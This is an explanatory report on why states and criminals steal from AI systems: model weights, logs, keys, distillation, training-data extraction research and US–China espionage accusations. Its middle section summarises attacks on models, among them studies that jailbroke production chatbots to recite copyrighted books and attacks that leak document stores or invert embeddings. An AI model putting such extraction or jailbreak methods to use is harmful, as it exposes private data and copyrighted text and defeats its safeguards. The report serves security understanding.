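# Why states and criminals steal data from AI systems, and what it is worth to them

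## What is there to steal in an AI system, and who would steal it?

An AI system is a trained artificial-intelligence model and everything attached to it: the documents it can search, its stored conversations, the accounts and keys that link it to other software, and the computers it runs on. The best-known kind is a chatbot or office assistant built on a large language model, which is software that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue the text it receives. The prompt is the text the model receives from a user or another program, including any document the user pastes in or attaches. Many organisations pay an inference provider, a company that runs models for others and so handles their prompts, instead of running a model on their own machines.

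Spies and criminals have stolen data from computers for decades, and much of what an AI system holds, such as mail, contracts, customer lists and passwords, would interest them wherever it was stored. The newer targets are the model itself, which is expensive to make but easy to copy, and the written record of what people asked it.

### What a thief can take

*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, lists leaks of the model, its training data, users' inputs and an organisation's internal data as separate harms. Separating them makes sense because they are usually kept in different places, and a thief who reaches one may not be able to reach the others. The guide covers only attacks specific to AI and assumes that ordinary security is working, so a full list of what is worth stealing must also include keys and computing capacity.

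Model weights are the numbers a model learned in training. Whoever copies them can run the model, given enough hardware, while the owner keeps the original. The weights are stored as files by the developer and loaded into the memory of every machine that serves the model. The files are large but manageable. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI lets anyone download a model that its description, *Kimi K3*, lists at 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes. That fits on a portable drive, and a connection of one gigabit per second would carry it in about three and a half hours.

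Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, captures part of the same value without access to the file. The result is an imitation rather than a copy. Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Kiribuchi and colleagues distinguish this from theft by intent and permission, and many providers forbid distillation in their terms of service.

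Training data is the text, images or records a model learned from. A company that adapts an existing model to one task may use a few thousand examples, while the developer of a general model uses terabytes of text. The data stays in the developer's storage, and the model does not need it to run. A thief who gains access to that storage can copy the data. A thief can also sometimes recover fragments by querying the model, because it retains some of its training data.

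Connected documents are the files, mail and records that an assistant can search while it answers, as opposed to what the model learned in training. They remain on the organisation's mail and file servers, often alongside a vector store, a database that arranges passages by meaning so that software can find related ones. The archive can be anything from a few gigabytes to many terabytes. The thief again gets a copy, and how much of the archive it includes depends on whose account the thief holds. Microsoft states that its office assistant, Copilot, cannot reach data that the user has no permission to open, so a thief using a junior clerk's login would get only what that clerk can open.

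Conversation logs, the stored records of prompts and answers, are also kept outside the model, usually in an ordinary database. They have to be, because each call to a language model is stateless, as *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) treats it, and the surrounding software sends the whole history, the relevant files and the descriptions of available tools every time. Long-term memory, the notes about a user that some assistants save and add to later prompts, has to be stored outside the model too. According to Microsoft, Copilot administrators can search the stored exchanges and decide how long to keep them, and users can delete their own. Collab365's *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain* adds that the history includes citations, so it also records which documents an answer drew on.

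Logs are small for what they contain. A million exchanges at five kilobytes each take up five gigabytes. A thief takes a copy of the log, and may be able to get it from either of two places, since an inference provider can keep its own log. Some providers offer zero data retention, a promise not to keep prompts and answers after serving a request.

Keys and login sessions are smaller still, about a line of text each. An API key is a secret string that lets a program use a paid service on its owner's account. A session token is a similar string that a website issues after login so that the user doesn't have to type the password again. These strings are stored in browsers, configuration files and source code, and No Starch Press' *AI Threats*, a textbook chapter, warns about keys that engineers leave in the notebooks where they train models. A stolen string is valuable only for the access it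 gives, which lasts until the string expires or the owner cancels it. That access can extend to other services. The US telecoms company Verizon (2026) describes a campaign in which attackers obtained access tokens from Drift, Salesloft's chat application, and used them to take customer data from Salesforce, a separate service where many companies keep their sales records.

Unlike the other targets, paid computing capacity is used rather than copied. The thief runs work on machines in the data centre of a cloud company or inference provider, and the account's owner is billed for it. The capacity is measured by a spending limit rather than in bytes. The security industry calls the unauthorised use of someone else's paid access to AI models "LLMjacking".

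The US standards body NIST defines data exfiltration as the "unauthorized transfer of information from a system", and OpenSSF's *Exfiltration* (2025) repeats that definition. Copying weights, documents or logs clearly qualifies. LLMjacking by itself does not, because the owner's data can stay where it is. Distillation is harder to classify, because the system sends its answers through its normal service to a customer who may have paid for them and then breaks the terms of use. Exfiltration is easy to miss because nothing disappears, so defenders sometimes plant a canary token, a fake secret that raises an alarm when anyone uses it.

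### Spying and making money

Espionage is theft in which the thief, or the state or company behind the thief, uses the stolen information. For example, a ministry might read another government's negotiating position, or an engineer might build a product from a stolen design. In monetisation, the thief makes money from what was stolen by selling it, extorting the owner with it, or using it, as with computing capacity. The aim affects what the thief takes and how. A spy can want a single document that nobody else would buy, and generally wants the owner never to find out about the theft. A criminal who sells data needs a buyer, while an extortionist needs a frightened victim and has to reveal the theft to get paid.

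Most thefts that come to light are financially motivated, though the share varies by industry. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches, meaning incidents in which an unauthorised party is confirmed to have obtained data. In finance and insurance, 98% of breaches had a financial motive and 3% an espionage motive. In manufacturing the figures were 87% and 15%, and in education 78% and 21%. These figures cover all kinds of computer systems, so they are weak evidence about AI systems in particular. They probably also understate spying, because undetected breaches aren't counted. Thefts that only use up a victim's AI allowance are left out too, because they disclose no data.

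Both motives also appear among state-sponsored actors. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that 74% of those in Verizon's 2025 edition had an espionage motive and 28% had a financial one.

### The thieves

Intelligence services have the most patience and money. Security researchers call their hacking groups, and others of similar skill, advanced persistent threats because they work quietly against chosen targets for years. The 2015 theft of background checks and fingerprints from the US Office of Personnel Management was close to pure espionage. It covered more than 20 million people, and No Starch Press associates it with a Chinese group. North Korea's Lazarus Group, by contrast, robbed Bangladesh's central bank in 2016. Both North Korea and Russia use cybercrime to raise money despite sanctions.

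The same chapter sets out a scale of attackers that the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, published in 2024 in a study of how to protect model weights. The budgets are upper limits:

| Attacker | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | One person, several days | $1,000 |
| Professional opportunist | One person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| Crime syndicate or insider | Ten professionals, several months | $1 million |
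| Standard operation by a leading state service | 100 specialists, one year | $10 million |
| Top-priority operation by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion |

An insider shares a row with the syndicates because existing access can make up for a lack of staff and money.

Rival companies want to catch up with a competitor or undercut it. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and three other Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, and thought the Chinese government probably knew. The agencies also listed which model each company targeted and how it disguised its requests,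 according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Even if the government knew, it may not have ordered the distillation. A company can distil a rival's model for its own profit while its government lets it happen and benefits, and such a case doesn't fit neatly into either state espionage or ordinary commercial cheating.

Insiders are employees and contractors who already have a login. Some work for a rival, or hope to. In 2024, US prosecutors indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Verizon attributes 22% of breaches in education and 5% in manufacturing to people inside the organisation, but its definition of an actor includes an employee who leaves papers in the seat pocket of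 a plane, so these figures don't measure theft alone.

Organised criminals divide the work among specialists. *The Changing Economics of Cybercrime-as-a-Service* (Singh, 2026) describes an economy in which each specialist is paid when they hand their work to the next. Infostealer groups often come first. An infostealer is malicious software that copies passwords, login sessions and files from a computer. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counted 7.4 million infected machines and 1.7 billion stolen credentials in the first half of 2026. The people who run the software rarely use the stolen data themselves. They sell it on forums, Telegram channels and specialised markets, according to CYFIRMA's *The Convergence of Infostealers and Ransomware*. Stolen sessions raise the price because they let a buyer skip the second login check, such as a code sent to a phone.

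Access brokers sell a working way into a particular organisation. Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) found that they asked higher prices in the second half of 2025 and focused more on large organisations and on sectors such as government, retail and IT. Ransomware groups, which demand payment after locking a victim's files or threatening to publish stolen ones, are natural customers. Resellers of AI capacity are a newer group. They gather accounts and keys, some of them stolen, and charge other people to use models through them.

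A broker does not need to know what the buyer intends. The broker could sell the same login to an extortionist or to a front for an intelligence service, so the intruder's identity is weak evidence of who will use the data.

### A firm of 5,000 people

A hypothetical firm with 5,000 employees has an AI assistant that can search its mail, files and customer records, and that stores every conversation. The firm rents its model from an inference provider, so it has no weights of its own that could be stolen.

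The log gains entries quickly but takes up little storage. Verizon found that 45% of employees regularly use AI on work devices, which would be 2,250 people at this firm. If each has ten exchanges on each of 250 working days, the firm adds about 5.6 million exchanges a year. At five kilobytes each, they take up about 28 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Some of the firm's secrets will be outside the log, because 67% of the AI users in Verizon's data reached AI services from work devices through accounts that did not belong to their employer. The data they most often sent to outside models in breach of company rules was source code.

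Attackers can also reach a firm through its suppliers. Verizon found that a third party was involved in 48% of breaches. It describes three ways a supplier can expose a customer: through a flaw in software the customer runs, through data the supplier hosts, or through a connection from the supplier into the customer's systems. An AI assistant bought from a supplier could expose a firm in all three ways.

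Each kind of thief would look for something different in the firm:

| Thief | What it would want from the firm's AI system |
|---|---|
| Intelligence service | Conversations and mail of executives and of staff who deal with governments; customer records that identify people it is watching; a login that lasts |
| Rival company | Source code, designs, prices and bids; engineers' questions about problems they have not solved |
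| Insider | Whatever the insider's own login opens and a new employer or a buyer would value |
| Infostealer group | Passwords, session tokens and API keys, in bulk and from any employee |
| Access broker | One reliable way in, preferably through an administrator's account |
| Ransomware group | Files and conversations that the firm would pay to keep private |
| Reseller of AI capacity | API keys and accounts with high spending limits, whatever the documents behind them |

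Several of these thieves can exploit the same login in turn. For example, an infostealer copies a sales manager's session token, and a broker buys it and resells it. The last buyer can then question the assistant with the manager's permissions and read the manager's past conversations.

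## Can the knowledge inside a model be read back out?

Someone who copied only the weights behind the sales manager's assistant would have a huge file of numbers, but no documents or conversations. The weights do retain some of the text the model was trained on, and researchers have recovered almost the whole text of a few famous novels from commercial models. But most training text leaves too faint a trace to recover, and a private fact that appeared only once is among the hardest things to extract.

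### How much a model keeps

During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. Most of these adjustments help with many texts, because they capture grammar, common facts or the usual layout of an invoice. Memorisation is the information the weights hold about one text beyond what general patterns would predict.

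Repetition increases memorisation because each copy of a text pushes the model's weights in the same direction. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) tested this with Comma, an open model, by giving it the start of passages from its training data. Comma produced the correct next 50 tokens in 0.9% of attempts when the passage had appeared once, and in 48.5% when it had appeared at least ten times. Only 26 passages had appeared that often, though another model gave a similar result.

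Models memorize rare wording for a different reason. General patterns do little to help a model predict a phone number, or a Japanese sentence in a mostly English collection, so it can get better at predicting such a text only by storing something specific about it.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, tried to measure how much information a model can hold. They trained small models on sequences of random tokens, which a model can predict better than chance only if it has stored them. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it took 704 bits to write down without the model's help. The researchers calculated how many fewer bits it took with the model's help, and counted that saving as memorised. As they added more sequences, the total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing the weights at double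 the precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so a bigger file does not necessarily hold much more.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could hold 450 gigabytes. Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a public collection of web text for training models, has 15 trillion tokens and takes up 44 terabytes, so the model could hold about 1% as much. Morris and colleagues put another collection of 15 trillion tokens at only about 7 terabytes, which would raise the share to about 6%. Newer models train on more text. DeepSeek lists its V4-Pro model at 1.6 trillion parameters and more than 32 trillion training tokens. At the same rate, that model could hold 720 gigabytes, while its training text would take up roughly 94 terabytes if its tokens take up as much space as FineWeb's.

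These percentages are rough. The 450 gigabytes measure information, and ordinary text compresses well, so they could represent several times as much readable text. But the same weights also have to store everything general that the model has learned. The larger uncertainty comes from extrapolating to a trillion parameters. The models in the random-token experiment had between 100,000 and 20 million, so the estimate assumes that capacity keeps growing in proportion up to 50,000 times the size of the largest model tested.

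Other experiments give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 2 bits per parameter, based on invented facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.78 bits in a different set-up. At those rates, a trillion-parameter model would hold 250 gigabytes or about 100 gigabytes, respectively. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters and a hundred passes through the data to memorise every fact in Wikidata, the public database that supports Wikipedia.

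Morris and colleagues then switched to real text with the duplicates removed. Once there was more text than a model could hold, it kept less about each item and relied more on general patterns. The exceptions were mostly texts with very rare words. One model could reproduce an entire Japanese sequence from a single token.

### Getting text out of the weights

Extraction means getting a model to output text it has memorised. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) explains that models also memorise text that nobody can extract. By convention, researchers count only matches of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because a shorter match can be a coincidence.

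Cooper was responding to *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which reported that commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books after further training on other books. Cooper objects that this figure counts matches as short as five words, and that the prompts included detailed plot summaries that could have given away some of the wording. The study also found matching passages of hundreds of consecutive words, which Cooper accepts as genuine. These long passages are good evidence that further training can make models reproduce memorised text, but the percentage does not reliably measure how much they reproduce.

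Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. They paired each book they tested from the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, with a newer book by the same author, published after the model's training. The newer book showed how well the model could guess that author's prose without having seen it. A passage counted as memorised only if the model gave it a higher probability than any original passage in the newer book.

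By this test the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and almost none of *Killer Instinct*. But an attacker could reliably extract only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word within 100,000 attempts at each passage. At a thousand attempts a second, some of the rest would take longer than the age of the universe. Extraction was much less successful with more ordinary text. Another open model, OLMo 2 32B, correctly continued only 0.74% of 5,000 Wikipedia passages for 50 tokens.

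The training data probably contained many more copies and quotations of the bestsellers, which would explain the difference between the books. Limited capacity can't explain it, because at 3.6 bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 70B could hold about 31 gigabytes, and a novel takes up around one megabyte.

Commercial models have safeguards against reciting copyrighted text, but these do not always work. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover 13 books from four models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue, and counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. Two of the models first needed a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's refusals. The results for the first Harry Potter book were:

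| Model | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the run | Jailbreak needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 | Yes |

The settings differed between models, so the table is not a ranking. The case it shows was also unusually successful, since most runs recovered 10% of a book or less, even though the researchers mainly chose books that earlier work had found to be heavily memorised. As a check, they tried a novel published after the models' training, and none of the four models could continue it.

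Earlier work had recovered much shorter pieces. According to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of exact sequences in 2021, some of them rare and sensitive. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues extracted text from ChatGPT, and the longest exact string was slightly over 4,000 characters, according to Ahmed and colleagues.

The researchers who recovered the novels already had the books, so they knew how each one began and could compare the output with the original. A thief usually doesn't have the document they are looking for, so they wouldn't know its opening words or be able to tell a real passage from a plausible invention. When GPT-4.1 continued *A Game of Thrones*, for example, it used the right characters and similar events, but the researchers found no extracted text in the result. Stealing the weights would let the thief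 avoid the provider's output filters and usage charges, but it wouldn't solve this problem.

### Public text, private records and connected documents

If a model was trained on public text, a thief could usually find the same facts much more easily with a search engine. DeepSeek, for instance, describes the data for its main training phase as publicly available information from the internet and licensed data. There can be exceptions, such as personal details that someone published by mistake and later removed.

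A model that a company has fine-tuned, or trained further, on its own records is a more tempting target. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted email addresses and phone numbers in the training data of four small models, then tested whether someone who knew the preceding text could recover them. In one experiment, they varied how often the same 50 secrets appeared in the data. They recovered none when each secret appeared once, 36% when each appeared five times, 90% at ten and 98% at fifty.

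The threshold varied a lot between models. At ten repeats, one of the others revealed 64% of its secrets and another revealed almost none. All four had only one or two billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning did not consistently increase how much personal data could be extracted from models with 8 to 12 billion parameters.

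Noor and colleagues also tried differentially private training, which limits each record's influence and adds noise. They recovered nothing from the resulting models, even at fifty repeats, but the models were less useful. One model's accuracy at judging whether a sentence follows from another fell from 79% to 47%.

Companies often fine-tune a model by training a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, and leaving the original weights unchanged. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured a storage capacity of about 2 bits per parameter for an adapter on one model, and noted that the true capacity could be higher. At that rate, an adapter with 20 million parameters would hold about 5 megabytes, which is enough for a long list of customers' phone numbers but far too little for a company's mail archive.

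When an assistant looks documents up, the software adds the most relevant passages to the prompt, where the model can copy them word for word. The model does not need to have memorised them, so it can reproduce a contract that exists in a single copy as accurately as one the firm has sent out a thousand times.

*Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua, 2026) shows how easy it is to confuse what a model has memorised with what it has copied from its input. The researchers looked for real email addresses and phone numbers that three older open models had memorised from the published emails of Enron, the bankrupt energy company. In their main experiment, 29–53% of the apparent leaks were already in the model's input, so the model could have copied them.

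Someone with access only to the chat window may be able to reach the document store. *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026) describes earlier attacks that made assistants leak their document collections, or used the answers to 30 ordinary questions to work out whether a collection contained a particular document. A thief who can copy the store directly doesn't need the model. *Privacy-Preserving Reasoning with Knowledge-Distilled Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes converting documents into adapter weights so that companies no longer have to upload them to the cloud as plain text.

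The vector store that indexes the documents holds embeddings, which are lists of numbers it uses to arrange passages. These numbers can reveal the text, even though they look unreadable. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tried to reconstruct short texts from embeddings made by three models. From one OpenAI model's embeddings, they recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones exactly, apart from capitals and spacing. The texts were only 60–80 characters long, and short pieces of computer code were harder to reconstruct. Passages in a company's index are often much longer, so these rates may not apply to them. Many systems also store the original passage next to its embedding, so an attacker who copies both doesn't need to reconstruct the text.

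### Facts or abilities

Someone who steals a model's weights mainly gains its abilities. The thief can run the model to write code, translate or analyse documents, regardless of the developer's restrictions on its use. The facts the model has learned are mostly public, and it may get them wrong. Distillation and stolen API keys also provide abilities.

A thief who steals conversation logs or documents connected to an AI system gets facts in their original wording, often with names and dates. Stolen training data provides the same, and a thief with enough computing power can also train a model on it. A stolen model that was fine-tuned on private records provides skill at its owner's work, along with any details that appeared often enough for the model to memorize. This combination would matter most if the records were classified.

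Stealing the provider's weights would therefore expose none of the 5,000-person firm's mail, unless the provider had trained the model on it. The firm's conversation log would be a far smaller file to steal, and anyone could read it without a model.

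## Why would a state steal an AI model or an AI company's research?

A state that steals a leading AI model gains abilities that another country spent a great deal of money, time and computing power developing. It can use the model without the developer's safeguards and study what a rival can do. In the publicly known cases, however, people mostly used easier methods than stealing a model. Chinese companies trained their own models on the answers of American models, and a Google engineer copied confidential documents.

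### What a state would gain

The most obvious gain is the money saved on training. RAND (2024), a study of how to protect model weights, cited estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, $78 million would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output, so stealing the model would avoid most of the expense for almost any use.

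Training has become more expensive since then. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), an essay critical of American policy, puts a single run for a leading American model at billions or even tens of billions of dollars. RAND's budget ceiling for a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states was $1 billion. That is more than ten times the estimate for GPT-4, but it would be much less than the cost of a run at several billion. The thief also avoids the months that a large training run takes and the failed experiments before it.

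China has a further reason to steal models, because the United States restricts its access to the advanced chips that developers use for training. Washington announced tighter limits in November 2026. Stolen weights have already been trained on American chips, but the thief still needs chips to run the model. A small cluster of machines could be enough for an intelligence service with a few hundred users but not for a company with millions of customers, so theft helps spy agencies get around the chip controls more than it helps industry.

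China's intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security, also reportedly pursues the chips. According to Deccan Chronicle's *China's Spy Agency Made Advanced AI Chips Priority* (2026), the ministry set up a working group under its chief, Chen Yixin, to help Chinese companies buy and smuggle them.

Stolen weights would also free a state from the developer's supervision. A commercial provider can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. A thief who runs the model on their own machines avoids the monitoring and account closures, and can remove the refusals with further training. RAND wrote that a thief would have a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse" stolen weights. Privacy probably matters at least as much to an intelligence service, because an officer who plans an operation with a commercial chatbot reveals the plan to the provider. Models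 that anyone can download already offer this freedom, so the advantage of theft is having it with a more capable model.

A state could also use a stolen copy of a model to learn what its rival can do. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to China's critical infrastructure. With a copy of such a model, Chen's ministry could find out which flaws the model detects in Chinese software and repair those first. It could also look for ways to mislead American systems built on the same model. This motive is a guess, since Chen did not say that the ministry wanted a copy.

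Notes on data, training methods and failed experiments help a developer build its next model, whereas stolen weights give the thief one finished model. Research is also easier to carry than weights. RAND pointed out that an engineer could memorize a model's architecture (the design of its network) and leave the building with it.

A state may be able to get AI research without stealing it. Britain's security service, MI5, said in September 2026 that a China-linked institute had funded academic research on AI and cybersecurity in Britain and quietly passed the findings to Chinese intelligence, according to The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026). MI5 suggested that more than 100 researchers may have helped without knowing it. Academics publish much of their work, so the benefit may have been an early look at the results and a list of useful people.

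### The American accusations

Distillation provides some of these gains without a break-in. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Caixin Global (2026). By Anthropic's figures, each account averaged about 670 exchanges, and the total is about what three firms like the hypothetical 5,000-employee one would produce in a year. OpenAI complained to the US House of Representatives about DeepSeek the same month.

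In a White House memo on 23 April 2026, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation, as PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026) reported. He warned that these companies could sell products that seem to match American ones on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International. They could also remove the original models' safeguards. But Kratsios conceded that the imitations lack the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*.

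At that point, most of the public evidence came from the American companies that complained of distillation. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argued for sanctions but acknowledged that the public record did not yet show how much any one Chinese developer relied on distillation.

In a joint advisory of 8 September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further and wrote that distillation was the core of the AI strategy of the six Chinese companies they accused. By their account, the billions of tokens came from millions of exchanges, going back to at least late 2024.

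| Company | Period | American models | What the agencies alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok | Took reasoning, legal and writing skills, among others, for R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok | Used Claude Fable 5 data for Kimi K3 and GPT-4o data for Kimi K2 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT-5 | Improved Qwen's programming, customer-service dialogue and image creation |
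| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude, Gemini | Took reasoning and programming skills for M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT | Improved Step 4's programming and its ability to carry out tasks |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Claude, GPT-5.5 | Extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 |

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic officially supports users in mainland China. The agencies wrote that Chinese companies get round this with "transfer stations", a grey market of intermediaries that pass requests on to American models and make it hard to tell who sent them. The trade is fairly open. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* describes research by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who found such services on the shopping site Taobao, on GitHub and on Telegram, some of them reselling access to Claude. In June 2026 China's Ministry of State Security warned that the services could leak users' data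 and send it abroad without authorisation, according to The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026).

The agencies said that distillation had made development significantly faster and cheaper for the Chinese companies, but they did not estimate how much time or money it saved. They called the $5.6 million that DeepSeek gave as the training cost of V3 misleading because it left out the true cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek's report on V3 had said that the figure covered only the final training and excluded earlier research and experiments.

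Distillation would be attractive because it is cheap. The agencies gave no exact total, but as a rough estimate, ten billion tokens would cost $150,000 at $15 per million, Anthropic's list price for output from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agencies said the companies cut costs further by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers.

Ten billion tokens would be 0.03% of the 32 trillion that DeepSeek lists for training V4-Pro. That is too few to replace the main training phase, but distilled answers could still matter a great deal later, when developers use far fewer examples to teach a model to reason, write code or follow instructions. The volume alone therefore doesn't show whether distillation is the core of a company's work. The agencies inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that it was, but they did not estimate how well a model such as Kimi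 K3 would have performed without Claude's answers.

Some of the agencies' details are also puzzling. They dated DeepSeek's distillation for R1 and V3 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but they listed as sources GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek had released the first versions of R1 and V3 by January 2025, though the agencies may have meant later versions. For Moonshot AI, they listed GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI had published for anyone to download. These problems don't refute the main charge, but they are a reason to be careful with the details about each company.

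The US government also said that distillation improves China's "military and cyberattack capabilities", according to Daily Maverick (2026). There is evidence for this in Chinese papers and patents. Reuters reviewed more than 80 of them and found that military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train domestic systems for defence, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

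### China's reply

China has denied the accusations and defended distillation. In April its foreign ministry called the American claims "entirely baseless", according to The Peninsula's *China calls US accusations of AI technology theft 'baseless'* (2026). In July, after American officials accused Moonshot AI of distilling American models to build Kimi K3, the commerce ministry flatly rejected the accusation and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to a translation by Georgetown University's CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The ministry also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to Prothom Alo's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*. After the September advisory, it accused Washington of double standards and of using distillation as a pretext for an industrial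 monopoly, according to Citizen Digital's *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'* (2026).

The flat denial is hard to reconcile with what Chinese researchers have published. For AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. In one paper from April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. In another, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used those to further train a Qwen model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is appealing because a developer pays for one expensive query and can reuse the answer many times.

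The defence of distillation itself is stronger, because the technique is not illegal and developers in many countries use it. The Fudan essay cites two early models, Alpaca and Vicuna, which researchers at Stanford and Berkeley built with the help of data from OpenAI's models. Its other main example is weaker. The American company behind the programming tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, but Moonshot had published that model's weights for others to use, so the company was not distilling a model or getting round anyone's restrictions.

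The dispute is over how the Chinese companies got access. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models to build competitors, and the American complaint is about fraudulent accounts, disguised requests and scale. Egypt Independent reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions only for covert campaigns that "cross the line into IP theft", which implies that some distillation does not. Nobody has settled where that line is. A US official told Reuters that at talks in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

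That official also said Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The Fudan essay adds that a developer cannot copy a network's design or efficiency from its answers, and that DeepSeek developed its own techniques in both areas. That is a good argument against crediting everything to distillation, but it doesn't establish how much of a Chinese model's skill at programming or reasoning came from American models' answers. To measure that, someone would have to train the same model with and without those answers, and no Chinese company has published such a test for a leading model.

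In the documents that Reuters reviewed, the Chinese government encourages distillation in general as a way to make AI cheaper for Chinese industry, but does not tell companies to distil American models.

No comparable Chinese accusation of foreign spying on a Chinese AI developer has surfaced. In April 2026 the Ministry of State Security publicised industrial espionage cases, including some in which insiders leaked semiconductor technology, according to Global Times' *Chinese state security authorities warn of industrial chain risks* (2026). These cases did not concern AI developers. When Chen named the two American models in September, he did not allege that anyone had used them against China.

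The ministry may prefer not to publicize a loss, so its silence is weak evidence that no such spying takes place. Foreign services also have less reason to steal Chinese weights, since many of the best Chinese models are free to download. They presumably still want unpublished research, users' data and any work for the military.

### Insiders

The best-documented theft from an American AI company was by an employee and involved no hacking. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whom US prosecutors charged in 2024, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the trial evidence in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While still at Google, Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. He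 told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, so the documents were valuable to them as a guide to building one.

Whether Ding was working for China is a separate question. He had applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai government and promised to help bring China's computing infrastructure to an international standard. The US Department of Justice said the evidence also showed that he intended to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

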